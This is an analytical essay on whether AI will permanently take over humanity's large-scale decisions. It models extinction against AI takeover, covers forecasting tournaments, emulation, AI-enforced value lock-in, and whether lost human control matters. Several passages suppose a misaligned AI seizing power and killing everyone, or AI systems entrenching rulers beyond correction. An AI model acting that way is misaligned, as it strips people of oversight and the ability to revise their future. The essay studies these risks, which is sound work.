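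On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, the most important decision on the list. They did not define control or agree on how to check it. A president who has ten minutes to respond to an AI's warning, and who chooses among options prepared by AI, might comply fully and still have little effective control. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France had gone further, promising to keep people involved in every action critical to informing or carrying out such a decision. Their commitment covers the advice a leader receives, but like the 2024 statement, it is only a promise.

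Arizona's law addresses rubber-stamping most directly, by requiring the reviewing doctor to exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. A similar rule could apply to a minister or a general, but someone would still have to find out whether their judgement was independent.

### Jobs that people may want people to do

Some roles may stay human no matter what AI can do, because people value having a person in them. A defendant may want a judge who knows what it is like to lose one's freedom. Voters may want legislators whom they can hold to account and who have to live under the laws they pass. A believer may think only an ordained person can give absolution. In April 2024 the American group Catholic Answers introduced an AI priest called "Father Justin", but after criticism the group made the character a layman within days.

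Having a human in such a role keeps the decision in human hands only if that person actually makes it. Believers value a priest's blessing because a priest gives it, so a machine can't take over the part that matters unnoticed. But AI can research a case, weigh the evidence and write the ruling before the judge signs it, leaving the judge to approve a decision that AI made. The same may be true when a legislator reads AI's forecast of a bill's effects and then votes on the bill, which AI also drafted.

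A machine can also hold the title while people keep the responsibility, so we can't tell who decides from whether the title belongs to a person or a machine. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement, but the president's decree made Rama responsible for setting it up and running it.

The roles that resist automation best are often those in which a person's presence matters most, such as priest, carer or athlete, but these roles shape few large-scale decisions. Judges and legislators do shape such decisions, and public attachment to human judges could preserve their jobs for centuries. However, only rules about how judges reach their decisions would keep them using their own judgement.

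### What a lasting reservation would need

Inspectors would have to detect violations, but automatically approving an AI's recommendation looks much like making a real decision, as with the general in the earlier example. Inspectors could examine records of what officials asked the AI, compare the officials' provisional decisions with their final ones, and question the officials without an AI assistant present. This would work better in courts and public agencies, which already have to give reasons for their decisions, than in company boardrooms or intelligence services.

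Within a country, the people who lose from a decision could help with enforcement. If a court could annul any ruling that a judge had not really made, the losing side would have a strong reason to look for evidence. Rival states have no court above them. Each could gain by delegating in secret, as the earlier game between two states illustrates, and few governments would let foreign inspectors watch them plan a war. Physical safeguards, such as launch systems that require two people to act, are easier to agree on, but they protect only the final step.

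In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that humanity needs both a way of living with AI in which people keep meaningful agency and a global security system stable enough to let them build it, and that each depends on the other. If they are right, domestic laws that reserve decisions for people are unlikely to last while states fear that a rival's AI will outmanoeuvre them.

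Reserving large-scale decisions for humans would also have to remain affordable, and the kind of cost matters as much as its size. Suppose human decision-making makes a country permanently 5% poorer than an otherwise equal rival but doesn't slow its growth. The country's share of their combined output falls from 50% to about 48.7% and stays there, a loss it could bear for ever.

Even a small difference in growth rates compounds over time. Suppose delegators start with 10% of the world's resources and grow by 3.1% a year, while everyone else grows by 3%. By the formula used earlier, delegators would reach half of the total in about 2,260 years unless something closed the gap in growth rates.

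Slower trials and constitutional debates probably impose mostly the first kind of cost, so people might keep control of them for a very long time. Worse choices about research and investment would slow growth itself. In war, a state that decides too slowly may lose everything at once.

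## Could extinction come first, and are there other exceptions?

The third exception is that humanity dies out before AI takes over the large-scale decisions. The likelihood of this depends on the yearly risk of extinction and the number of years before that takeover.

### A race between extinction and AI

Let *x* now be the yearly chance that humanity goes extinct from some cause other than AI, and *a* the yearly chance that AI takes over large-scale decisions for good. Suppose that both stay constant and never happen in the same year. Extinction comes first if it happens in year one, or if neither event happens in year one and extinction happens in year two, and so on. The probability is

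*x* + (1 − *x* − *a*)*x* + (1 − *x* − *a*)²*x* + … = *x*/(*x* + *a*).

If *x* is 0.1% and *a* is 3%, this is 0.1/3.1, or about 3%. If *a* is 10%, it drops to 1%, and if *a* is 0.3%, it rises to 25%.

A delay also gives extinction more time. Suppose a ban or a technical obstacle keeps AI from taking over for *D* years, after which the yearly chance is 3% as before. Extinction then comes first with probability

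1 − (1 − *x*)<sup>*D*</sup> × *a*/(*x* + *a*).

| Years before AI can take over | Chance that extinction comes first, if *x* is 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3% |
| 100 | 12% |
| 500 | 41% |
| 1,000 | 64% |

Even if AI never took over, a constant annual risk of extinction would eventually make extinction certain. If that risk were 0.1%, a permanent ban would preserve human control for only 1,000 years on average. To preserve it for longer, people would have to keep lowering the risk of extinction, just as they would have to keep lowering the risk of the ban breaking. If the annual risk of extinction started at 0.1% and fell by 1% of its current value each year, humanity would have about a 90% chance of never going extinct.

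### How high is the risk from other causes?

The main evidence about extinction risk from natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes, is humanity's survival so far. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) that this risk can't be as high as 1% per century, because humanity has survived about 2,000 centuries. The chance of surviving that long would be about 2 in a billion if the risk were 1% per century, compared with 82% at Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 per century.

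One objection is that anyone who asks the question will find that their species has survived, whatever the risk was. But a typical mammal species lasts around a million years, or 10,000 centuries, which points to a similar extinction rate. This evidence doesn't depend on our own survival.

The same method is of little use for estimating risks that people create. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. If they had carried a 1% risk of extinction every year, humanity would still have had a 44% chance of surviving this long. Estimates of these risks therefore depend mostly on judgement.

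In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at 1 in 6. He estimated the risk from AI that isn't aligned with human values at 1 in 10, from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and from unforeseen human activity at 1 in 30. He gave 1 in 50 to a mixed group of risks that included nanotechnology and dystopias, and 1 in 1,000 each to nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. Ord warned that each number could easily be three times too high or too low. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, MichaelA considers even that range surprisingly narrow for such a topic.

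Ord's estimates of existential risk from sources other than AI combine to about 9% per century, or 0.09% a year. That is close to the 0.1% in the example, so if AI had a 3% yearly chance of taking over, extinction would come first about 3% of the time. The chance of extinction coming first should be lower on Ord's view, because his "existential catastrophe" also covers a permanent collapse or dystopia that leaves people alive.

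More than half of the 9% comes from the unforeseen and mixed groups, for which there is hardly any evidence to check. Much of the rest comes from engineered pandemics, and *Exaggerating the risks part 13 Ord on biorisk* argues that Ord doesn't give enough support for that estimate. Another reason for caution is that when someone estimates many poorly understood risks, the largest estimates are likely to have the largest upward errors.

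In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord gave no new numbers but said that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. The worst path for carbon emissions no longer looked realistic, and scientists had narrowed the range of warming they expected from a given amount of carbon. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to war, and their last major arms treaty was due to expire in 2026. He noted, though, that scientists knew of no way that an all-out nuclear war with the arsenals of the time would kill everyone. He saw large changes in the risks from pandemics and AI, but no clear direction.

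### What forecasters thought in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) produced much lower estimates. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and tried to change each other's minds. Nobody would know for decades whether the forecasts about 2100 were accurate, so the organisers paid people partly for predicting what the other participants would say.

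The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The table shows the median answers for particular causes. The experts in each row specialize in that risk.

| Cause | Ord, 2020 (existential catastrophe within 100 years) | Experts, 2022 (extinction by 2100) | Superforecasters, 2022 (extinction by 2100) |
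|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.0018% |

The gap between the two groups was widest for engineered pathogens, where the experts' figure was 100 times the superforecasters'. But only seven biorisk experts answered that question in the final survey. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, adds that the organisers recruited some experts with an interest in existential risk, so the experts may not represent their field. About 42% of all the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes such risks very seriously.

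Four months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when they could not be proved wrong for decades. How the question is asked may matter too. Members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the organisers asked for odds instead of percentages.

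A good record on short-term questions doesn't show whom to believe either. By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate, and that accuracy had almost no correlation with views on extinction.

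The disagreement between the experts and the superforecasters makes little difference here, because extinction is unlikely to come before an AI takeover on either group's figures. The experts' extinction risks from nuclear war and pathogens add up to about 1.6% by 2100, or 0.02% a year. If AI has a 3% chance of taking over each year, extinction would come first about 0.7% of the time. The superforecasters' figures for the same causes give about 0.04%. These sums are rough, because medians don't add up exactly and some causes are missing. Even if we counted all the non-AI risk in the superforecasters' 1% total, the result would still be below 0.3%.

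Both groups of forecasters also underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Faster progress makes *a* larger and leaves less time for extinction to come first.

More recent estimates are less useful here. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers who work on existential risk and AI safety gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. That figure includes the risk from AI, and it combines extinction with disempowerment, although the argument depends on the distinction between them.

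### Extinction caused by AI

If AI kills everyone, the third exception holds only if humans were still making the large-scale decisions beforehand. Suppose terrorists use an AI system to design a virus, and it wipes out humanity while people still run governments. The exception holds, because extinction came before AI took over. If AI had already been running governments for 50 years when it caused the same disaster, the exception would not hold, because human judgement would already have stopped determining the future.

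A misaligned AI that seizes power and kills everyone within a week is harder to classify. People never deployed it for large-scale decisions, so the exception technically holds. But AI decided what happened during that week, which is the outcome Dung's argument describes.

Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for AI risk is hard to divide between such cases. He mainly discusses AI that seizes control, but also mentions misuse and a "slow slide into an AI-controlled future", and MichaelA could not tell which of these the estimate includes. Counting all of Ord's AI risk as extinction before a takeover would only raise the chance that extinction comes first from about 3% to about 6%.

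Much of the danger from AI probably comes after AI can do what people do. Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with the organisers, reports a follow-up survey about AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour. The superforecasters who answered had given AI a 0.225% chance of causing extinction by 2100, but they put the chance of extinction by then at 1% if such AI arrived by 2070.

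AI could also increase the risk of extinction from other causes while people are still in charge. Ord warns that language models may help more people learn how to make dangerous pathogens. The simple calculation does not allow for the yearly chances of extinction and AI takeover rising together. If they rose to 0.5% and 10% respectively, extinction would come first about 5% of the time.

### Collapse without extinction

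A nuclear war or a pandemic might destroy industry but leave survivors. If they never rebuilt it, they would never develop transformative AI, and the first exception would apply. It applies whenever the AI never exists, even if nobody chose to refrain from building it. If the AI already existed but people had not yet put it in charge, the loss of power stations and chip factories would keep it out of use, and the second exception would apply.

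Like a ban, the collapse would have to be permanent. But recovery seems likely if enough people survive. Farming began independently in several parts of the world, and survivors would have books, tools and scrap metal that the first farmers lacked. However, they would have less coal and oil near the surface, which could make a second industrial revolution harder. Europe recovered after the Black Death killed at least a third of its people, though most of its farms, towns and institutions remained.

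The tournament's forecasts suggest that disasters with survivors are much more likely than extinction. Superforecasters gave a 9% chance that at least a tenth of humanity would die within a five-year period by 2100, nine times their figure for extinction. Most such disasters would be far too small to end industry for good. The tournament's definition of extinction also included any fall in population below 5,000, although a few thousand survivors might eventually repopulate the world.

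A long collapse would make extinction more likely to come before transformative AI, since a small population without modern medicine might not survive the next disaster. Collapse therefore makes exceptions already on the list more likely and doesn't need its own entry.

### People who become partly artificial

In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, the philosopher Vinding points out that "AI" could mean several things. The AI in power might be machine learning software or brain emulations, which are copies of human brains running on computers. Or people might stay in power while gradually improving their brains with gene technologies and implants, until most of their intelligence is artificial.

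Brain emulation poses a problem for step 3. A working copy of a brain can do the same intellectual work as the original, so it counts as AI under step 1. But if an emulation of a finance minister has the minister's memories and values and reaches decisions in the same way, its judgement seems human in every respect that matters for setting a budget. AI would then make the large-scale decisions, but human judgement would still determine the outcome.

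It seems better to define human judgement by how a decision comes about than by whether it happens in a living human brain. Requiring a living brain would keep step 3 true and make the conclusion apply to the emulated minister, but the conclusion would be much less interesting. We can instead call a judgement human if it comes from values and reasoning that people developed for themselves, and if the mind making it can still question and revise them. Under this definition, emulation needs no fourth exception, but step 3 applies only to AI whose judgement is not human in this sense.

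An emulation might not stay human for long, though. Whoever runs the computer could edit it, copy it thousands of times or delete copies that object to their work. If companies repeatedly kept only the most productive copies and edited them, later versions might have little in common with the original person.

Implants raise a similar problem. Without implants, a central bank could measure an AI's influence by having committee members record their own choice before seeing the AI's. If an implant puts the recommendation directly into a member's thoughts, the member may be unable to say what they would have chosen without it. A company that updates the implant could change the member's decisions without the member noticing. The member has effective control only if they can recognise and reject such changes.

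Enhancement could also help people keep control. An emulation running 1,000 times as fast as a brain would do a year's thinking in under nine hours, which would remove one of the main reasons for delegating to other AI. But enhancement would have to arrive in time. Children born with edited genes would need about two decades to grow up, while AI is currently improving within months. If people need AI to develop emulation, they may have delegated many decisions to AI by the time emulation arrives.

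Vinding also notes that being "in power" is a matter of degree. Some countries might let AI govern while others kept human governments, and settlements in space could eventually be too far apart to affect one another. The second exception would not apply, because people would have deployed AI for large-scale decisions, yet human judgement would still shape part of the future. This leaves a gap in the argument as stated, because step 3 holds for the whole long-run future only if AI makes the large-scale decisions everywhere that matters, or if places governed by people eventually lose out to those governed by AI.

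### A future that people fix in advance

People might also settle the future before AI can. A world government could make its laws permanent. If those laws banned transformative AI or kept it out of large-scale decisions, and people always obeyed them, one of the first two exceptions would hold.

The harder case is a government that puts AI in charge of carrying out its laws but forbids the AI to change them. AI might then decide how much to invest and which enemies to fight for the next million years, within limits that people had set. The judgement of the people who wrote the laws would still determine part of the outcome, but nobody alive could revise it. If the conclusion covers all human judgement, including that of the dead, it needs a fourth exception for cases where people fix the most important features of the future before AI takes over. The conclusion is true without that exception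 if it covers only people who can still change their minds.

Human governments have been bad at making anything permanent. Their founders die, and their successors reinterpret the rules or lose power. A regime without AI would have to avoid both reinterpretation and loss of power for as long as humanity lasts, though one that used AI to enforce its rules might do better. The fourth exception is therefore unlikely to come about through ordinary laws and institutions alone.

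However, people can permanently settle smaller parts of the future without any lasting institution. They have already driven many species to extinction, and some of those losses may be irreversible. Decisions made before AI takes over will still have effects afterwards, so the argument can establish at most that people would stop determining whatever had not yet been settled.

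## What would be lost if AI made the decisions?

If none of the exceptions comes about and AI permanently takes over the large-scale decisions, how much people would lose depends partly on how much control they had before. They may never have had much.

### Did people ever control the long-run future?

Nobody decided that humanity should take up farming and live in states. Garfinkel listed some consequences on the podcast Hear This Idea. Populations became denser, work became more specialised and political hierarchies appeared. Slavery and disease probably became more common, while killings probably became rarer once states could restrain people. His interviewer added that farming began independently about ten times, so it can't have depended much on any one group's choices. Groups could hardly refuse to farm either, since farmers tended to take over the land of those that didn't.

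In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Assadi counts the rise of agriculture as a past example. If the largest changes in history happened this way, humans lacked control over the future long before AI.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe described how competition could have this effect in a 2015 article on technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society more than society shapes technology. Scholars mostly use the term to dismiss each other's claims, but Dafoe defended a moderate version. Societies try out many tools and ways of organising themselves. The ones that help to win wars or create wealth spread, whether or not any inventor or ruler intends it, because the societies that use them conquer or outgrow others, or are imitated.

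Dafoe also thought that determinists and their critics could both be right, depending on the scale. North and South Korea have had access to much the same technology since 1945, yet political decisions, many of them made by foreigners, left one a poor dictatorship and the other a rich democracy. Decisions mattered a great deal over those 80 years, but over 10,000 years almost all of humanity ended up in farming states, whatever individual rulers decided. Still, some cultural differences last for centuries. Vegetarianism has long been much more common in India than in China, even where the climate and crops are similar.

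Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks that people lose control of the future even without conquest, because their descendants have other values. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he assumes that human culture can take very different forms, that it has changed about as fast as technology and the economy, and that all three will change more than 50 times faster within a century or so. If he is right, our descendants will soon have values very unlike ours, with or without AI, and might even take over while we are still alive. The weakest assumption is the acceleration, which is hard to explain without AI or something similar, such as brain emulations.

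In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions what follows from Hanson's view. He argues that even if we are glad the ancient Greeks failed to impose their values on us, this proves little, because almost everyone is glad to have the values they have. People who wanted to maximise suffering would also be glad that nobody had stopped them from existing. Carlsmith prefers to ask whether the Greeks themselves, after reflection, would be glad that they failed. If good arguments would have convinced Aristotle that slavery was wrong, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

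Hanson, however, denies that reasoning did much to change values. In that case the Greeks might be horrified by us no matter how long they reflected, and we should expect to be horrified by our own descendants. Carlsmith points out that this would give us a reason to seek more control over the future.

### What AI would change

Hanson's argument is about whether one generation can control the next. When people repeal their grandparents' laws, the grandparents lose control, but human judgement still determines what happens. If AI made the laws, human judgement would no longer determine what happens.

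Until now, societies have needed people's work and loyalty to compete successfully. If AI removed that need, as in gradual disempowerment, competition would continue without one of the main things that have kept its results tolerable.

Biology also limits how much human values vary. People in very different cultures feel pain, become attached to their children and want friends. An AI system doesn't need a body or a family, so its values could be much further from ours than those of any human society. When Hanson asked his followers, most said they feared unaligned AI far more than unaligned humans, because humans would still share more of their values. He complained that they couldn't explain much about why. Shared biology is at least part of an explanation, though AI that learns from human writing may pick up some of the same values.

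People could therefore have no less freedom to choose their future than the first farmers had, and still end up with something much worse.

AI might also give some people far more control than anyone has had before. Assadi argues that a world government, strong coordination between states, or a strong advantage for defenders could in principle stop competitive pressure. AI might help with any of these, for example by checking that states keep their treaties, or by making a slow-growing country almost impossible to invade. The people directing the AI could then choose a future instead of accepting whatever competition produced.

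### If AI carries out human values

The natural reply that people keep control as long as AI does what they want is ambiguous, because "what they want" can mean several things. Suppose a country lets AI set its retirement age.

An AI that acts as a servant follows instructions. If voters ask for a retirement age of 65, the AI sets it at 65, perhaps with a warning that pensions will run short.

An AI acting as a trustee follows the values people already have, even when their instructions conflict with those values. For example, it may know that most voters would rather work two more years than leave their grandchildren with heavy taxes, so it sets the retirement age at 67.

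A more ambitious AI would act on the values people would hold after reflection. In 2004 the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be. Such an AI might conclude that the voters, after enough thought, would care as much about strangers as about themselves, and it might then send half of the pension fund to poorer countries.

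Voters keep effective control over the servant AI if they understand what they are asking for. Understanding this is harder if the AI also supplies their information, as with the council and its bridge.

Control over a trustee depends on whether people can dismiss it. Edmund Burke told the electors of Bristol in 1774 that a member of parliament owed them his judgement and would betray them if he gave it up for their opinion. By 1780 many of them disliked how he had used that judgement, and he withdrew from the election because he expected to lose. Burke acted as a trustee, but the electors could still replace him. An AI trustee that nobody could remove might serve people's values just as faithfully, but its users would have no remedy if it misread them.

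With the AI that acts on reflective values, people's actual judgement may make no difference. If the voters protest about their pension fund, the AI can answer, perhaps correctly, that they have not reflected enough. The outcome would then depend on human values but not on human judgement, so step 3 would still hold even if alignment of this kind were perfect. Such alignment would still be a reason to mind the conclusion less. The AI might also work out that people would want a veto even after reflection, in which case it should give them one.

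All three also face the question of whose values to follow. Suppose three equally large groups of voters rank three priorities for their country:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Growth | Equality | Tradition |
| B | Equality | Tradition | Growth |
| C | Tradition | Growth | Equality |

If two thirds of voters prefer growth to equality, two thirds prefer equality to tradition, and two thirds prefer tradition to growth, an AI that must follow the majority needs a further rule to choose among them. If it compares growth with equality and then compares the winner with tradition, tradition wins. If it starts with growth and tradition, equality wins. Whoever sets the order of the comparisons therefore determines the result, even though the AI follows the majority at every step.

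Parliaments have the same problem, but a new majority can change the procedure after the next election. People who hand the choice to AI need a similar way to change both its goals and how it combines their views. Otherwise, the people who set it up will have decided for everyone who comes later.

### How a few early choices could last

Rulers have mostly failed to bind later generations, because they die and their successors change the rules. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in a 2022 report, *AGI and Lock-in*, that AI could remove these obstacles.

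Under one definition, a feature of the world is locked in at a certain time if people could not have predicted its long-run form before then, and far fewer possibilities remain afterwards. A locked-in feature may still change within a narrow range, and lock-in is a matter of degree.

The philosopher William MacAskill summarises the mechanism in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Imagine that one state dominates the world and wants its constitution to last for ever:

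1. It trains an AI to understand the constitution and to have enforcement as its goal.
2. It gives that AI enough power to enforce the constitution, for instance by making every military and police robot obey it.
3. It stores copies of the AI in many places.
4. As the working AI systems learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

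Copying the file is the easy part. Suppose the state keeps ten copies, and each has a 1% chance of being damaged or destroyed in any year. At the end of each year, the state uses a checksum, a short number computed from the file, to find bad copies and replaces them. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten copies fail in the same year is 0.01<sup>10</sup>, or 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>. Over a million years, the chance of losing the file would be about 1 in 100 trillion.

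People pass on their values much less accurately. If each 25-year generation kept 98% of the previous generation's values, 45% of the original values would remain after 1,000 years and less than 2% after 5,000.

The ten copies will not fail independently if an enemy bombs every site or an official replaces all the files at once. Enforcement therefore matters more than storage. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution could pursue its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers backed it and gave it the means to defend itself. MacAskill adds that two rival states could bind themselves with an AI-enforced treaty if each could verify that the other's military AI would obey it.

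A lasting regime might not need to oppress anyone. MacAskill expects that people will eventually be able to choose the preferences of most new minds, including those of their own children. A dictator could then fill a country with citizens who sincerely approved of the dictatorship. The dictator wouldn't have to die, either. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill imagines Stalin making a digital copy of himself in the 1950s and putting further copies in the Politburo, the police and the army. Ordinary people might also make their own values permanent. A believer, for example, might choose to become incapable of doubt.

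A short period in power could lead to a much longer one. Leaders who could hold power for only ten years might use that time to develop better surveillance that keeps them in office for another thirty, and then develop treatments that let them live for centuries. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

In all these cases AI might make nearly every decision, yet a few human choices would fix the most important features of the future. In open-ended drift, by contrast, nobody would fix any goals, and AI systems could compete, rewrite themselves and train their successors until their values had no recognisable connection with any person's. Either way, people would lose the ability to revise their society. A locked-in future would at least follow somebody's values, but it could also preserve their worst mistake for a million years.

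One intermediate possibility is that an AI could enforce a few limits, such as a ban on seizing power, and leave the rest open. Germany's constitution similarly forbids amendments that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, but lets parliament change most other things. Carlsmith also wants people who try to influence future values to leave room for moral progress. It is difficult to protect the right to change course without giving anyone the means to abolish it.

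Hanson distrusts attempts to control values from the centre. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he criticises MacAskill for wanting a central power strong enough to halt change for a while and limit competition between values. Earlier, in *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, he warned of the worldwide control needed to stop every team from creating AI with unapproved values, but he thought "value totalitarianism" deserved a place among the possible responses.

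Whether lock-in would work is uncertain. In his 2018 talk, Garfinkel said that past examples were rare. A few choices about major religions have lasted thousands of years, but few others have lasted even hundreds. MacAskill replies that a roulette wheel is also unpredictable while it spins, yet the ball always settles in one slot. History may have been so changeable because nobody had the technology to stop it. This possibility is a good reason not to rely on past failures, but it doesn't show that the technology would work. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, on Cold Takes, Karnofsky names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his own case that this may be the most important century.

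The fourth step in MacAskill's list also has a problem, because the original AI would have to judge situations its makers never imagined. Madison's ghost would likewise need someone to explain mobile phones before ruling on whether the police may search one. If the original AI keeps learning, its goals may change. If the state reloads it each time, someone has to tell it what has happened since, and that person can influence its decision. Lock-in for a few centuries therefore seems much more plausible than lock-in for a trillion years, though a few centuries would be long enough to matter.

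### Would losing control be bad?

Many people think self-government matters in itself. Kwame Nkrumah, who led Ghana to independence, campaigned on the slogan that his people preferred "self-government with danger to servitude in tranquillity". A Ghanaian could agree with him without believing that the new government would build better roads than the British had. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave whose master is kind and never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any moment. By that standard, people who lived comfortably under an AI they could not remove would also be unfree, even if it never harmed them.

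One objection is that few people have much control to lose. A voter in a country of 50 million has almost no chance of changing the result of an election, and no say in what happens in 500 years. If AI took over, that voter's life might continue much as before. A defender of self-government can answer that what matters is living under rules that one's equals made and can change, which has value even for people who never cast a deciding vote. But that value is easier to see in a town or a nation than in humanity as a whole, which has never governed itself.

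Other people think only results matter. If AI would prevent wars and cure diseases that human governments would not, they see no reason to let people die to keep human officials in charge. Hanson gives this view some historical support. He thinks most people would have voted against most past changes if they had understood what was coming, and that humanity owes part of its progress to their ignorance. His example is nuclear energy. Fifty years ago the public believed it could see a nuclear future clearly, and in effect voted against it. If more foresight and control would also have stopped industrialisation, perhaps people are better off without more of either.

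Even someone who cares only about results has two reasons to value human control. The first is that people want a say, and ignoring a strong and widespread wish is itself a bad result. The second is that nobody knows for certain which results are good. Many educated people in 1700 would have confidently included slavery in an ideal constitution. A society that can change its mind has some chance of correcting an error like that, which an AI pursuing a fixed idea of the good would lack. This second reason supports keeping decisions open to revision, but it would support human control in particular only if people were better than AI at noticing moral mistakes.

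Hanson offers a third view. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he argues that future AIs are literally our descendants, not alien competitors. He says natural selection favours instincts that make us support our descendants even when they differ greatly from us, so fighting AIs would be "a huge evolutionary mistake".

This argument is weak as it stands. Natural selection explains why people have certain instincts, but not what they should value, and many people who choose not to have children are not making a mistake. AI also carries none of our genes. It does inherit much of our culture, which is a better reason to feel some kinship with it, just as parents can be proud of an adopted child who takes over the family business.

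How well the comparison with children holds depends on what the AI is like. Hanson expects AI systems to think and act roughly as people do, because developers will train them for jobs that people used to hold. Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AI systems that fit into the human economy will share human values. A con artist, for example, can fit into an office without sharing his colleagues' values. Carlsmith also doubts that laws and social pressure will keep protecting people once AI has most of the hard power.

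What would be lost also depends on whether AI can have experiences. If it can, its happiness and suffering should count for something, and a future without human control might still contain many good lives. Otherwise, AI systems might go on inventing and building for a very long time with no one there to enjoy it. Anyone who wants to hand the future to AI as a worthy heir first needs good evidence on this question, and nobody has it yet.

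Even Hanson's supporters need some standard of worthiness. Daniel Faggella runs a series of interviews about how to define and create a "worthy successor" to humanity. His interview with Hanson is titled *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, which suggests one possible standard. In it, Hanson warns that humanity is losing the ability to adapt that once made civilisations robust. Adaptability may be necessary for a successor to last, but it can't be enough to make one good, since viruses are adaptive too.

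These views are hard to compare in the abstract because, as Vinding points out, "a future dominated by AI" covers very different worlds. AI might hold most of the power in an elected government, or it might hold total power, limited only by physics, which is far more than even North Korea's government has. How much power AI has also doesn't determine how it uses that power, since a very powerful government may still consult people and a weak one may terrorise them.

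If voters could remove AI from government and understood enough to know when they should, they would keep effective control, and Nkrumah's followers might have little to object to. If AI had total power, defenders of self-government would object however well it behaved, while those who care only about results would judge it by how it treated people. One reader of Carlsmith's essay argued that AI systems may not unite against people, just as intelligent people don't unite against everyone else. That would make a single AI dictatorship less likely, but people could still lose influence while rival AI systems competed.

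### Could anyone steer the outcome?

Even if losing control would be bad, people today may not be able to do much about it. In his 2018 talk, Garfinkel distinguished the importance of a change from the leverage people have over it. An Englishman in 1780 who understood that industry would transform the world could hardly have done anything to improve the world of 2018. Electricity, steel and the wheel were also enormously important, and it is just as hard to say what their early developers should have done differently for our sake.

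People have leverage only when an outcome could go either way, the result will last, and they can foresee whether it will be good or bad. If an action raises the chance of a better outcome by *d*, and that outcome is better by *V*, the expected gain is *d* × *V*. Raising the chance of gaining 1,000 units by 0.1 percentage points is worth 1 unit on average, while raising the chance of gaining 10 units by 20 percentage points is worth 2. If people can't tell whether their efforts will help or harm, *d* is zero, and so is the expected gain, however large *V* is.

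The objection is a particular problem for the argument from delegation, because the stronger the evidence that competition will push everyone to delegate, the less anyone can do to prevent it. Permanently keeping a ban in place or reserving decisions for people would need constant upkeep, as the example of the 5,000-year moratorium on farming showed.

Garfinkel later gave part of an answer on Hear This Idea, where he said that the safety of AI may be easier to influence than the results of farming were, because almost everyone wants AI to do what its users intend. If researchers find reliable methods in time, developers will have every reason to adopt them, and the resulting world could be fairly stable. If dangerous systems spread first, people may lose control of them and never regain it. Either outcome could last, and a modest amount of early research might determine which one happens.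 Such research gives people little influence over whether AI ends up making the decisions, since safe AI is more tempting to delegate to, but it does give them some influence over what the AI will do afterwards.

People may also be able to influence whether war happens. Garfinkel guesses that if the Cold War were replayed many times with small changes at the start, the United States or the Soviet Union would use nuclear weapons against the other in at least a tenth of the replays. Small decisions during the Cuban missile crisis may therefore have mattered enormously. But he points out that avoiding war in one decade only postpones it unless the risk eventually falls towards zero, perhaps because each peaceful decade makes both sides less nervous.

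Lock-in would give early choices more influence over the long-run future because they could maintain themselves. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill estimates that this century will remove about a third of the variation in how good the future could be. He thinks most of this reduction will come from events other than extinction or an AI takeover, such as the founding of institutions that AI enforces. The figure is his personal judgement. Garfinkel said in 2018 that he did not expect truly irreversible decisions about AI any time soon. He also thought it was hard to know what anyone should want to lock in, since the world may change so much that a sensible rule becomes harmful.

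Vinding doubts that leverage requires a sudden change or a single powerful AI. Someone who wanted to influence one dominant system would have to guess which system that would be. When power is spread out and change is slow, people can work on laws, institutions and shared values that affect many decision-makers at once. They also have more time to notice their mistakes.

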